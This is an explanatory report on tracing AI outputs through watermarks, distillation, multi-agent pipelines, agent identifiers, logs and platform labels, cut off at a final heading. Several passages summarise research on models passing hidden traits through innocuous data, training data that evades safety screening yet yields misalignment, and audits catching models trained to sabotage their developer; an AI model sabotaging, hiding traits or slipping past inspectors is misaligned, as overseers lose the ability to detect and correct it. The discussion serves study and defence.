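A picture that passes through two companies' systems may collect two watermarks. *WARP* (2026), a set of tests for image watermarks, finds that most survive when a different method adds a second watermark. Applying the same method a second time damages most of them, unless the method uses a secret key and the second key is different. Marks that a generator builds into a picture while making it are practically unaffected by marks added later.

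Losing an earlier watermark could matter more as companies adopt the same watermarking technology. OpenAI already puts Google's SynthID in its images. If a picture from one company goes through another company's editor and both use the same method, whether the first mark survives may depend on whether they use different keys. If it doesn't survive, the second mark still shows that AI was involved, but anyone trying to trace the picture to its first source may lose the only link.

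*Signpost Watermarking* (2026) describes a mark, called a signpost, that is designed to coexist with other watermarks. It measures accuracy as the share of hidden bits that a detector reads correctly, where 50% is guessing. When a video carried both a signpost and a competing mark, accuracy stayed above 99% for each. In still images, adding another signpost reduced accuracy to 87% for the paper's own mark and 72% for TrustMark, an established watermark. The designers are not concerned about two signposts in one image because they expect nobody to deploy them together. That is reasonable if the industry agrees on a single signpost, but companies in a pipeline could easily add different ones if they don't coordinate.

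### What the Code of Practice demands

The Code asks for text marks that survive paraphrase where feasible, but sets no minimum rate. The table shows how differently the methods perform.

| Watermark | Change to the output | Detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green mark in diffusion text (Ameen and colleagues) | One rewrite | 14–41% | About 5% |
| The same mark, stronger setting (Kim and colleagues) | One paraphrase | 8.5% | 1% |
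| OpenMark, in open weights (Xue and colleagues) | One paraphrase | 32% | 1% |
| In-context marks (Liu and colleagues) | One paraphrase | 45–63% | 1% |
| SemField, in sentence meaning (Gumma and colleagues) | Average of fresh text and four paraphrasers | 88–90% | 1% |
| Three image marks (Wu and colleagues) | Edit by FLUX | 16–75% | 1% |
| The same image marks | Edit by FLUX after retraining | 98–100% | 1% |

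The rates are not strictly comparable, because the experiments used different models, lengths and paraphrasers. They still show that the standard providers must meet will depend heavily on what "feasible" means. If an authority compares a provider only with the methods companies use now, the standard will be low. Rijo reported that OpenAI's detector finds its own text mark only 17% of the time after a quarter of the words change. If the authority treats SemField as proof of what is feasible, the same provider will have to explain why its mark is weaker. It would probably point to the cost of drafting 64 sentences for each one it uses, and the AI Act allows it to take costs into account.

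Signatories can also largely choose how to present their results while they test against internal benchmarks. For example, a compliance report could accurately list either an AUC of 0.90 or a detection rate of 32% for Xue and colleagues' watermark. To compare providers fairly, a common benchmark would have to specify the false positive rate, the length of the text and the model that rewrites it.

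## Outputs reused to train other models

At every hop so far, a person could still look at the output, even if its marks were gone. When a developer trains a new model on an output, only its effect on the model's weights remains. That effect may not show until months later, when the new model answers someone's question.

### How outputs become training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student to give similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The company also accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent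 accounts. A joint advisory on distillation, issued in September by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), names six Chinese companies and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from American models. Model providers can block suspicious accounts, but they have much less control over conversations that a developer buys from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as elusive.

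Developers also train on AI outputs without meaning to. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions crowd workers who use ChatGPT to write the examples that developers pay them to write by hand. Text collected from the web includes AI text too, so the journalist's article about the doctor could enter a later model's training data.

When a model is trained on the article, a program converts the text into tokens and adjusts the model's weights to make those tokens more likely. No person reads the accusation or decides whether to believe it, so a label warns no one. The EU's exclusion for outputs that pass only between machines may also cover text that a company generates just to train another model. The next point of use comes when a patient asks the new model about the doctor. The answer is a new output from another provider's system,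 and carries that provider's watermark or none.

### Testing a model for another model's watermark

A watermark can leave a trace in a model trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues call this radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images. They had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without the red-green watermark. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1, on mixtures with different proportions of marked and unmarked pairs.

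The ordinary detector finds very little sign of the watermark in the student's answers. The green list in this experiment depended on the two preceding tokens, so the student is more likely to produce green tokens only after pairs that appeared in its marked training text. Sander and colleagues therefore give the student prompts like those behind the training data, and score only tokens that follow pairs common in the teacher's marked text. They also count each combination of tokens only once and skip pairs that already appear in the marked prompt. Without the second step, the test produced overwhelming evidence against models that had not been trained on any marked text. In a dispute between two companies, such a result could support a false accusation.

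The test also needs far more text than ordinary detection does. Suppose a quarter of tokens are green by chance, and the tester wants a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 times. By the z-score formula, a single text of 300 tokens needs a surplus of about 11 percentage points, while the 600,000 tokens scored in this experiment need only 0.24 points. Collecting that many usable tokens takes roughly 10,000 questions.

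A tester who has the student's weights can run the teacher's marked text through the student and check whether the tokens it predicts next are green. This method met the one-in-100,000 standard when 5% of the training data was marked, while a tester who could only ask the student questions needed about 10%. If the teacher's owner had kept the answers it sold to the student's developer, 1% was enough in both cases. The EU's Code of Practice makes logging outputs optional, so many providers may not have kept those answers.

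### What weakens the trace

A watermark that depends on more of the preceding tokens is harder to forge, but it leaves a weaker trace in a student model trained on the marked text. When Sander and colleagues watermarked all of the training data, the probability of getting their result by chance was typically about 1 in 10⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 1 in 10¹⁰ with two, and 1 in 25 with four, which is weak evidence. The trace was also much weaker when they questioned the student in languages other than English, the language of its training data. Fine-tuning the student again, this time on human text, weakened the evidence from about 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10⁸.

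A newer method from Meta, described in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), looks for the trace in how each of the suspect model's answers would change the weights of a small, clean model trained on it. The method calculates the same changes for fresh answers from the teacher, marked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that clean models' answers also cause, it ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely each one's effect matches the suspect's. If the suspect never trained on the marked text, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of coming first.

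They tested 1,200 student models, which they had trained to solve mathematics problems, for each length of watermark window (the number of preceding tokens the watermark uses). At a 0.1% false positive rate, the method detected 79% of the students when the window was one token and 45% when it was three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for Sander and colleagues' method. Most of the students the new method missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so a developer can't easily escape detection and still get what it wanted from the teacher.

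The method has limits, though. With a three-token window, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples were marked. Sander and colleagues succeeded with 10% marked, but their student trained on far more text with a shorter window. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning examples also reduced detection to chance, even with a one-token window. A tester who had the weights and the original training examples could still detect most of those students. The tester also has to guess which subject the student was trained on. Chang and colleagues detected nothing when they asked everyday questions of students trained on mathematics, and they warn that such a result doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on marked text.

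These tests are well suited to a company that suspects a competitor of copying its model, but much less suited to the journalist's article. All of these experiments involved fine-tuning on fairly concentrated marked text. In a large web collection, one company's marked text is probably a small share, and much of it will have lost its signal when other models rewrote it. A positive result also shows only that some of a company's text was in the training data. The doctor would learn which provider's outputs the new model had trained on, but not whether those outputs included the accusation.

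Radioactivity can also cause text to be attributed to the wrong model. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a student can learn to write text that its teacher's watermark detector recognises, so someone could blame the teacher for harmful text that the student wrote. Traces that a student picks up by accident are usually too weak to cause this in a single article.

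*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that a watermark can pass from a teacher model to a student even when the teacher supplies no text and only scores the student's answers. Image watermarks pass on less consistently. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025), existing watermarks did not pass to latent diffusion models, even after 800 rounds of training on a single marked picture. These models compress each picture before they learn from it, and the compression filtered out the mark. *SERUM* (2026) introduces a watermark that does pass on, with detection rates of 52% to 97% at a 1% false positive rate. A regulator could therefore trace the reuse of the doctor's portrait only if its provider had chosen a watermark that passes on to the models trained on it.

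### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A watermark is a pattern added on purpose. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's outputs can also carry its own traits, even when the data is unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer containing anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. The original Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. With Qwen's usual opening instruction, a student trained on numbers from a teacher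 that loved wolves named the wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers. The training had no effect when the teacher loved dolphins.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this happens because the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks, and training on those numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When the experimenters removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

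The original work by Cloud and colleagues suggested that transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, meaning the same weights before fine-tuning. They gave a mathematical argument that training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher, and they found no transfer between models with independent starting points. According to an intuitive explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a pattern in the numbers can produce a love of wolves only if the student's weights connect the two in the same way as the teacher's.

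More recent evidence shows that this condition is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained student models on number sequences from many different teachers and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students favoured their teacher's preferred animal more than every control did, and the median rise in that animal's probability among those students.

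| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
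| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurs, but it is usually weak when the student sees only the teacher's text. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which a company normally has for its own models but not for a competitor's.

The replications disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile and found that it vanished when they trained all of the model's weights rather than a small set of added ones (LoRA), but Tang and colleagues obtained it with full training on a small model. Other work found that paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, so it would be unlikely to survive a pipeline like the doctor's. The risk is probably highest when a company trains a new version of a model on outputs from an earlier version with the same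 base. Nearly all of these experiments concern favourite animals, trees or colours, so they don't show that a belief about a named doctor could pass through a list of numbers.

### What inspecting each output misses

Subliminal learning is still a serious problem for the judge test, which depends on the harm being visible in the output itself. A list of three-digit numbers looks harmless, and the filter in these experiments was stricter than any a regulator could apply to ordinary prose.

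Reading the outputs more closely wouldn't help either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. When number frequencies carry the trait, no single sequence contains it. An inspector would have to compare thousands of outputs with those of an unbiased teacher, and would also need to know that a slight excess of certain numbers indicates a bias toward wolves.

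Text can affect the models trained on it even without hidden signals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that what people write about AI, including science fiction and technical papers on AI misbehaviour, shapes the behaviour of models trained on it. It would be absurd to ban either kind of writing. According to a research newsletter, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), training on harmless answers from well-protected models can give another model much of a harmful capability it lacked. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. As with harm that arises from several outputs together, a regulator could approve every item and still miss the effect on the model trained on them.

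### Records of data and tests of the later model

Regulators could respond by requiring records of where training data came from. Suppose a developer knew which "teacher" model had produced each part of its data, and which base model that teacher was built on. It could then exclude the outputs of a teacher that later proved faulty, and avoid training a student model on outputs from a teacher with the same base. Watermarks would help to build such records, and *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists keeping generated text out of training among the uses of its watermark.

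The records would have to go back more than one step. In one set of Tang and colleagues' experiments, teacher models with similar measured preferences passed those preferences on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed them. A developer who only questioned the teachers would have missed this difference.

Records are also least likely to exist when a developer has hidden how it obtained a model's outputs, which is when they matter most. The US agencies describe resellers that automatically obscure who is using a model, and a grey market of proxies that makes use harder to trace. A developer who gets its data this way has a strong reason not to record the source. A radioactivity test can sometimes contradict a false record, which may be its best use for a regulator, but the regulator would need cooperation from the teacher model's provider,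 which holds the watermark key.

The other reply is to test the trained model and worry less about its data. There is some evidence that this works. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor and an automated assistant five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. The auditor and assistant identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and according to the newsletter's summary, automated auditors alone miss subtler sabotage.

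Tests can also miss a trait if they are run under the wrong conditions. The student that named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the opening instruction used in its training. An auditor who tested it without that instruction would have had little reason to suspect the trait. Tests therefore have to reproduce the conditions in which people will use the model, and a developer who releases the weights can't know all of those conditions.

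A duty to test the trained model regulates models rather than outputs, because it falls on the developer before any particular output exists. Howard's argument that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour implies that whoever retrains a model should test the result, so such tests are still needed. A duty to keep records of training data is a milder form of model regulation, because only the developer can carry it out.

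Rules on outputs still apply when the new model answers a patient. If it repeats the claim that the medical board suspended the doctor, she can complain about that answer without proving how the model learned it. The journalist can still correct the article and the platform can still take it down, but these remedies no longer help her as much as they did earlier, because a model already trained on the article may keep repeating the accusation until its own developer intervenes.

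## Agents and harm that no single output shows

A group of agents can harm the doctor without making any false statements, unlike a model that repeats a false claim it learned from the journalist's article. Each agent passes on accurate information, and the pieces mislead only when somebody reads them together. An inspector who checks every fact in every output may therefore find nothing wrong.

### A profile made of true sentences

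Suppose a website for patients uses agents to write short profiles of local doctors. A planner model gives each of three search agents one source to summarise in a sentence. A writer agent combines the three sentences, a checker agent compares them with the sources, and a publishing tool puts the profile online. Nobody reads any of this until the page is public.

The first search agent reports that the medical board opened a review of the doctor's clinic in March. The second reports that she stopped seeing patients in April, and the third that a patient sued the clinic in May over a wrong diagnosis. All three sentences are true, but the board reviews every clinic every five years, the doctor is on parental leave, and the lawsuit is about a colleague. The agents left these details out because the planner had asked each of them for one sentence.

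The writer puts the events in date order, and the checker confirms that every sentence matches its source. A patient who reads the profile will probably conclude that the doctor is in trouble with the board, much as she would from the invented story about the suspension.

In a pipeline like this, each output is the next agent's input, and most outputs never reach a person. The EU's marking duty doesn't cover these intermediate steps. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs from agents doing programming, travel planning and other tasks, and these runs averaged 156 recorded steps. Agents can also start other agents to do part of the work. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned that no methods existed for determining when an agent has done this.

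A reviewer who judged the finished profile as a whole and looked up the missing details could still catch the problem. No reviewer could do so if a patient asked three companies' assistants one question each and got the same three sentences as separate answers. The accusation would then exist only in the patient's mind, with no output for anyone to correct or take down.

An inspector could search for harmful combinations instead, but their number grows quickly. A run with 156 outputs has 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three. In this case, the inspector would have to check groups of three, because it takes three sentences to mislead the patient.

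### What an inspector can learn from outputs

There is also a theoretical case against relying on outputs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines an inspector as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it, for example with a refusal. The set can be defined by form, such as with a list of banned words, or by meaning. The paper gives three arguments that such an inspector must sometimes fail.

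One argument concerns programs, which models often write. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, states that no general procedure can examine any program and decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. An inspector therefore can't sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem assumes idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It still gives reason to expect that harmful programs will be hard to identify, and people who try to detect malicious software do find it hard.

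Their next argument does apply to texts of limited length. What a text means depends partly on what its reader knows. If two people have agreed that a remark about the weather stands for "the board has suspended her", the remark is as damaging between them as the plain sentence. Under any rule that permits some texts and forbids others, one can pair some forbidden texts with permitted ones, and a list of such pairs is a code. If the model can follow the code and the reader might know it, the inspector can't rule out that a permitted text stands for its forbidden partner. A rule that treats paired texts alike must therefore permit everything or forbid everything.

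This proof sets a very high standard, because the inspector has to be certain about every code a reader might know. It shows that an inspector can't guarantee catching every harmful text, but one could still catch most of them in practice. The doctor's patients don't share a secret code with a chatbot, so a platform that found most of the plain accusations against her would help her a great deal.

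The third argument fits her case better. Someone who knows how the parts of a forbidden text fit together can obtain each part separately and assemble them. A rule applied to one output at a time can't prevent this, whether the rule is about form or meaning, because each part is harmless. Glukhov and colleagues were thinking of deliberate attackers. In an agent pipeline, the planner and the writer supply the structure, so the same thing can happen without anyone intending it.

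Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, whose usual tools include controlling access and monitoring users. They also consider restricting a model to pre-approved answers, which would be much safer but far less useful. Monitoring users requires watching a system over time, which goes well beyond judging its outputs. The website could adopt a milder version by having its checker read the full sources and consider what a patient would conclude from the profile. This would guarantee nothing, but it would probably have caught the three misleading sentences.

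### Finding the step that went wrong

If the doctor complains, somebody has to work out which agent to fix. Researchers call this failure attribution. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs. Software assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and people designed it by hand in the other 58. Experts read each log and agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

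The designers then asked language models to find the same answers by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. At best, the models identified the agent about 54% of the time and the exact step about 14% of the time. The step is much harder to find because an agent usually acts several times in a run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods with random guessing. On the automatically assembled teams, a random guess finds the step 19.1% of the time, and the best of the three methods found it 17.8% of the time.

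Newer methods are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on the full set, 72.3% for finding the agent and 52.7% for finding the exact step. It works out which steps used which earlier results, traces how suspected errors spread, and asks a model to choose the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. With the same underlying model, the three original methods found at most 31.5% of the steps, so much of the gain comes from tracing the errors. Liao and colleagues also trace errors, but with an older model, GPT-4o. They found the step in 50.0% of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 32.8% of the others, or about 45% overall.

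Tracing where information came from doesn't show where it went wrong. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) describe a program that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. A record of sources would lead back to the program, which had made no error. Guo and colleagues therefore also check how each agent used what it received. Adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. On three of four sets of runs, checking only the handoffs most likely to contain the error (13% to 23% of the total) worked at least as well as checking them all.

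Errors in longer runs are still very difficult to trace. Zhang and colleagues' 1,140 failures are about seven times as long as those in Who&When, and half of the decisive errors happened at least 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the hotel total. The best method found the responsible role in 51.1% of runs and the exact step in 24.1%. Always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have identified the right role in 40.3%. Better models helped only slightly. On a sample of 200 runs, four large models using this method found the exact step in between 27.0% and 31.5% of runs.

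Some very high scores are misleading. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its designers made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the injection can leave traces. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the error in 310 of 311 runs, so a program can almost always find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning, whatever that reasoning says. Models fine-tuned on these runs found at least 99.7% of the errors, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. General models without this training lost at most 9 points. A company could therefore in good faith offer a court a tool that fails on real cases despite a nearly perfect test score.

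### When experts disagree about the culprit

People also find it hard to agree on the decisive step. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators studied the same run independently, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of these pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements for the final version, but a method that matches the settled answer a quarter of the time looks less bad given how often the annotators disagreed.

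Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single cause. They asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 runs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with a program. On this view, tests that allow only one correct answer make models look worse than they are, and a good tool should list several plausible steps with reasons.

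This seems right for the doctor's profile. Under the rule in Who&When, the planner is at fault, because a request for context would have prevented the harm. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead places the decisive step where a later agent fails to catch a mistake, if catching it was that agent's job. The checker would then be at fault if its job included looking for misleading impressions. Both rules are reasonable. The choice between them hardly matters to a developer who wants to repair the website, since she can change both agents. It matters much more if different companies supplied the planner and the checker and the doctor wants one of them to pay.

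These studies also start with a run already known to have failed. The profile system did what its owner asked, and its log would record a success. Somebody outside the system has to notice the harm before anyone can look for its cause.

### Why a record of outputs is not enough

Chen and colleagues' main finding is that failures are easier to trace when logs record more than agents' outputs. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. They estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer can't reliably find the cause from these logs. They then collected 220 failures with complete records of inputs, outputs, tool requests and settings. With complete records, their main method identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. With outputs alone, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a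 correction would have helped, raised step accuracy to about 33%.

In the doctor's profile, the sentence about the lawsuit looks the same whether the search agent ignored a line about her colleague or never received it. The fault probably lies with the agent or its instructions if it ignored the line, and with the source or the tool that fetched it if the line never arrived. If a law required companies to keep outputs but not inputs, an investigator couldn't tell which had happened.

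### Identifiers for agents

Before anyone can ask for a log, they have to know who ran the agent. Watermarks don't help when an agent clicks or buys something, because those actions contain no words or pixels in which to hide a signal. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which would show whether an agent took part in an interaction and which one it was. An identifier would cover an agent's use of tools and services as well as its text and images.

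In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe what such a scheme might record. It would verify the identity of a person or company and link it to the agent, as a licence plate and a registry link a car to a driver. It could add certified facts, such as which tools the agent can use and how much it may do without approval. An agent ID would hold this information for one instance, a running copy with its own user, history and tools. Thousands of people may run copies of the same agent for different purposes, so the product's name alone would be of little use to the doctor.

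*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a hash of a model's weights does not identify one agent, because all agents built from the same release share it. The paper favours decentralised identifiers, which are unique codes that people can generate without a central provider. No single company then controls the register, but a unique code is of little use to the doctor unless somebody has checked who is behind it.

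An identifier that everyone could read would threaten users' privacy. A patient might send an agent to ask about an embarrassing illness and not want her name attached to every request. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls for a protocol in which the injured party sends details of what the agent did to the company that supplies it, and the supplier matches them to a particular run. The paper's example is an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, where the victim and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. Such a protocol would let honest users avoid constantly disclosing their identity, but it would help much less when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no supplier to ask.

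Standards for all this are at an early stage. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft proposal called *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and launched a wider initiative on agent standards. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk by one of its authors, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the proposed project would be a demonstration using commercially available technology, leading to a practical guide. The project focuses on agents within organisations, where an employer can decide which agents get an identity and what they may do. The agent in the doctor's story posts to strangers on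 a public site, where nobody has that authority.

### Logs held by the party under suspicion

The doctor could use an identifier to find out whom to contact, but not why the profile was misleading. To explain that, the website's owner would need a log like the ones Chen and colleagues collected. The owner could protect the log with hashes and signatures, as C2PA does for pictures. Each entry would contain a hash of the entry before it, and the owner would sign the latest entry. If someone altered an early entry, the hashes after it would no longer match.

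However, the owner is also the party under suspicion, and it has the signing key, so it could rewrite the entire log and sign it again. It could prevent this suspicion by sending the latest hash to an outside body every day. The hash is a short string of characters that would reveal nothing about the log's contents but would expose any later rewriting. This takes little effort and would be a sensible minimum for any logging duty.

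As with signed pictures, a signature can't show that an entry was true or complete when the owner recorded it. Other companies' records can expose some gaps, because a platform has a record of what an agent posted and a search service has a record of what it searched for. But each company generally sees only the requests to its own service. The planner's instruction to write one sentence per source may never leave the owner's computers, in which case nobody else can supply it if the owner didn't record it.

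Storing the logs need not cost much. Suppose each of 156 steps adds 500 tokens, and each agent receives everything written so far. A log that copies the full text at every step would hold about 6.1 million tokens, compared with 78,000 for the outputs alone. A log that stores each passage once and refers back to it would hold little more than 78,000. Keeping the logs secure and paying people to investigate them would probably cost more, and a small website would find this harder to afford than a large platform would.

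Privacy is a more serious objection, because the inputs that make attribution more accurate are the most sensitive part of the log. They can include patients' questions, private emails and medical records. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that a company running an agent may choose not to store inputs, to respect users' privacy. A law could limit how long companies keep full logs and who may read them. Keeping logs only briefly would protect users, but the log might be deleted before the doctor learned of the profile.

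Logs would help least if the patient had asked three companies' assistants one question each. Even if every company kept a complete and accurate log, each would contain only a true answer to an innocent question. Somebody would have to combine the patient's conversations from all three companies to discover the harm, and few patients would want anyone to be able to do that.

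## What platforms show and how readers respond to labels

A platform is usually the last step before the public sees an output. The doctor's portrait may still carry signed metadata or a watermark when it arrives there, but her patients will see a label only if the platform checks for these signals and displays what it finds. Platforms did this more often in 2026 than in 2025, though they still missed many realistic fakes. Experiments suggest that labels are better at helping readers recognize AI involvement than at preventing harm.

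### From upload to label

When the agent uploads the portrait, the platform can check whether it is AI-generated by reading the file's metadata, looking for a watermark, running a classifier on the image, or asking the uploader. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, lists nine platforms that look for embedded signals, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The platform then makes its own copy for display, often without the metadata.

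*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared four platforms' rules for uploaders in August. TikTok and YouTube required people to label realistic AI content, and X did not. Instagram required labels for video and audio but not for images, so the agent's operator could have posted the portrait there without labelling it. On 2 December Instagram announced that people who fail to label realistic AI images and videos will no longer appear in its recommendations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Such a penalty makes sense because some studies have found that labelled posts get less engagement, which gives uploaders a reason not to label them.

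Even when a platform adds a label, readers may not see it. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, readers could see 60% of Instagram's labels, 82% of YouTube's, and all of TikTok's and X's without opening the post's description.

### What the audits found

In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, using ten popular AI tools. They posted the files from new accounts and checked for labels a day later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Files from one tool, Luma, had only a visible logo, but leaving them out raises the share only to about 65%. Instagram and X labelled OpenAI's files, but TikTok and YouTube did not.

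Earlier audits found lower rates. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested one video from OpenAI's Sora, and the online publication Indicator ran two larger tests.

| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One video on eight platforms | Only YouTube disclosed it, inside the description |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
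| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

The audits used different files, so the table can't show exactly how much any platform improved. Instagram's rise is still too large to ignore, and it probably came from recognising marks it had previously missed. IPTC (2026), which maintains a metadata standard for the news industry, reported that in March Instagram seemed to read the simple metadata field that Meta's own tools fill in, but not the C2PA records that Google and OpenAI use. LinkedIn did the reverse, and Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of the C2PA record. As a result, many files with valid marks went unlabelled.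 By September, Instagram was labelling files from both Google and OpenAI.

These tests are easier than a real pipeline because the auditors uploaded fresh files that nobody had edited or reposted. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts that were already circulating, by searching for words such as "flood" and "war" along with some terms about AI, and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 posts from searches on risky subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which the platforms had labelled 14, or 33%. With so few cases, the true labelling rate for such deepfakes could plausibly be from 20% to 47%. Across the whole hand-checked sample, deepfakes with visible view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

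One would expect the lower rate after several hops, since people may have removed the marks or used tools that never added any. The rate also excludes the most convincing fakes, because the annotators counted a post as synthetic only if they could see clear signs. None of these audits covers text, so they don't show whether a platform would label the accusation next to the portrait.

Advertisers disclose even less, if Resemble AI is right. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by the company, which sells detectors and so benefits from finding undisclosed AI. It flagged about one in 11 of the ad files it checked. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the files made without AI, roughly 340 of the 3,379 flags would be mistakes, leaving about 3,000 files with undisclosed AI.

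### Generators that don't mark their output

A platform can read a machine-readable mark only if the generator added one. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty applied. They made at least two pictures with each, including one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, then inspected the files and the companies' documentation. They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), some of which marked only certain pictures. Nine systems (18%) added visible labels, and five of those let users remove them.

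Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems, many of which were apps built on someone else's model. A company that watermarks pictures in its own chatbot may not watermark those that customers make with the same model through its programming interface. The doctor's portrait is therefore more likely to lack a mark if it came from a small app, even one that runs a well-known company's model.

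The new laws also require companies to offer detectors. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies and ran 243 tests. Seven of the companies had no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images its own generator had made. The tests took place within weeks of the laws taking effect and before the EU's December deadline for existing systems, so a repeat in 2027 would be more informative.

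### AI labels on real photographs

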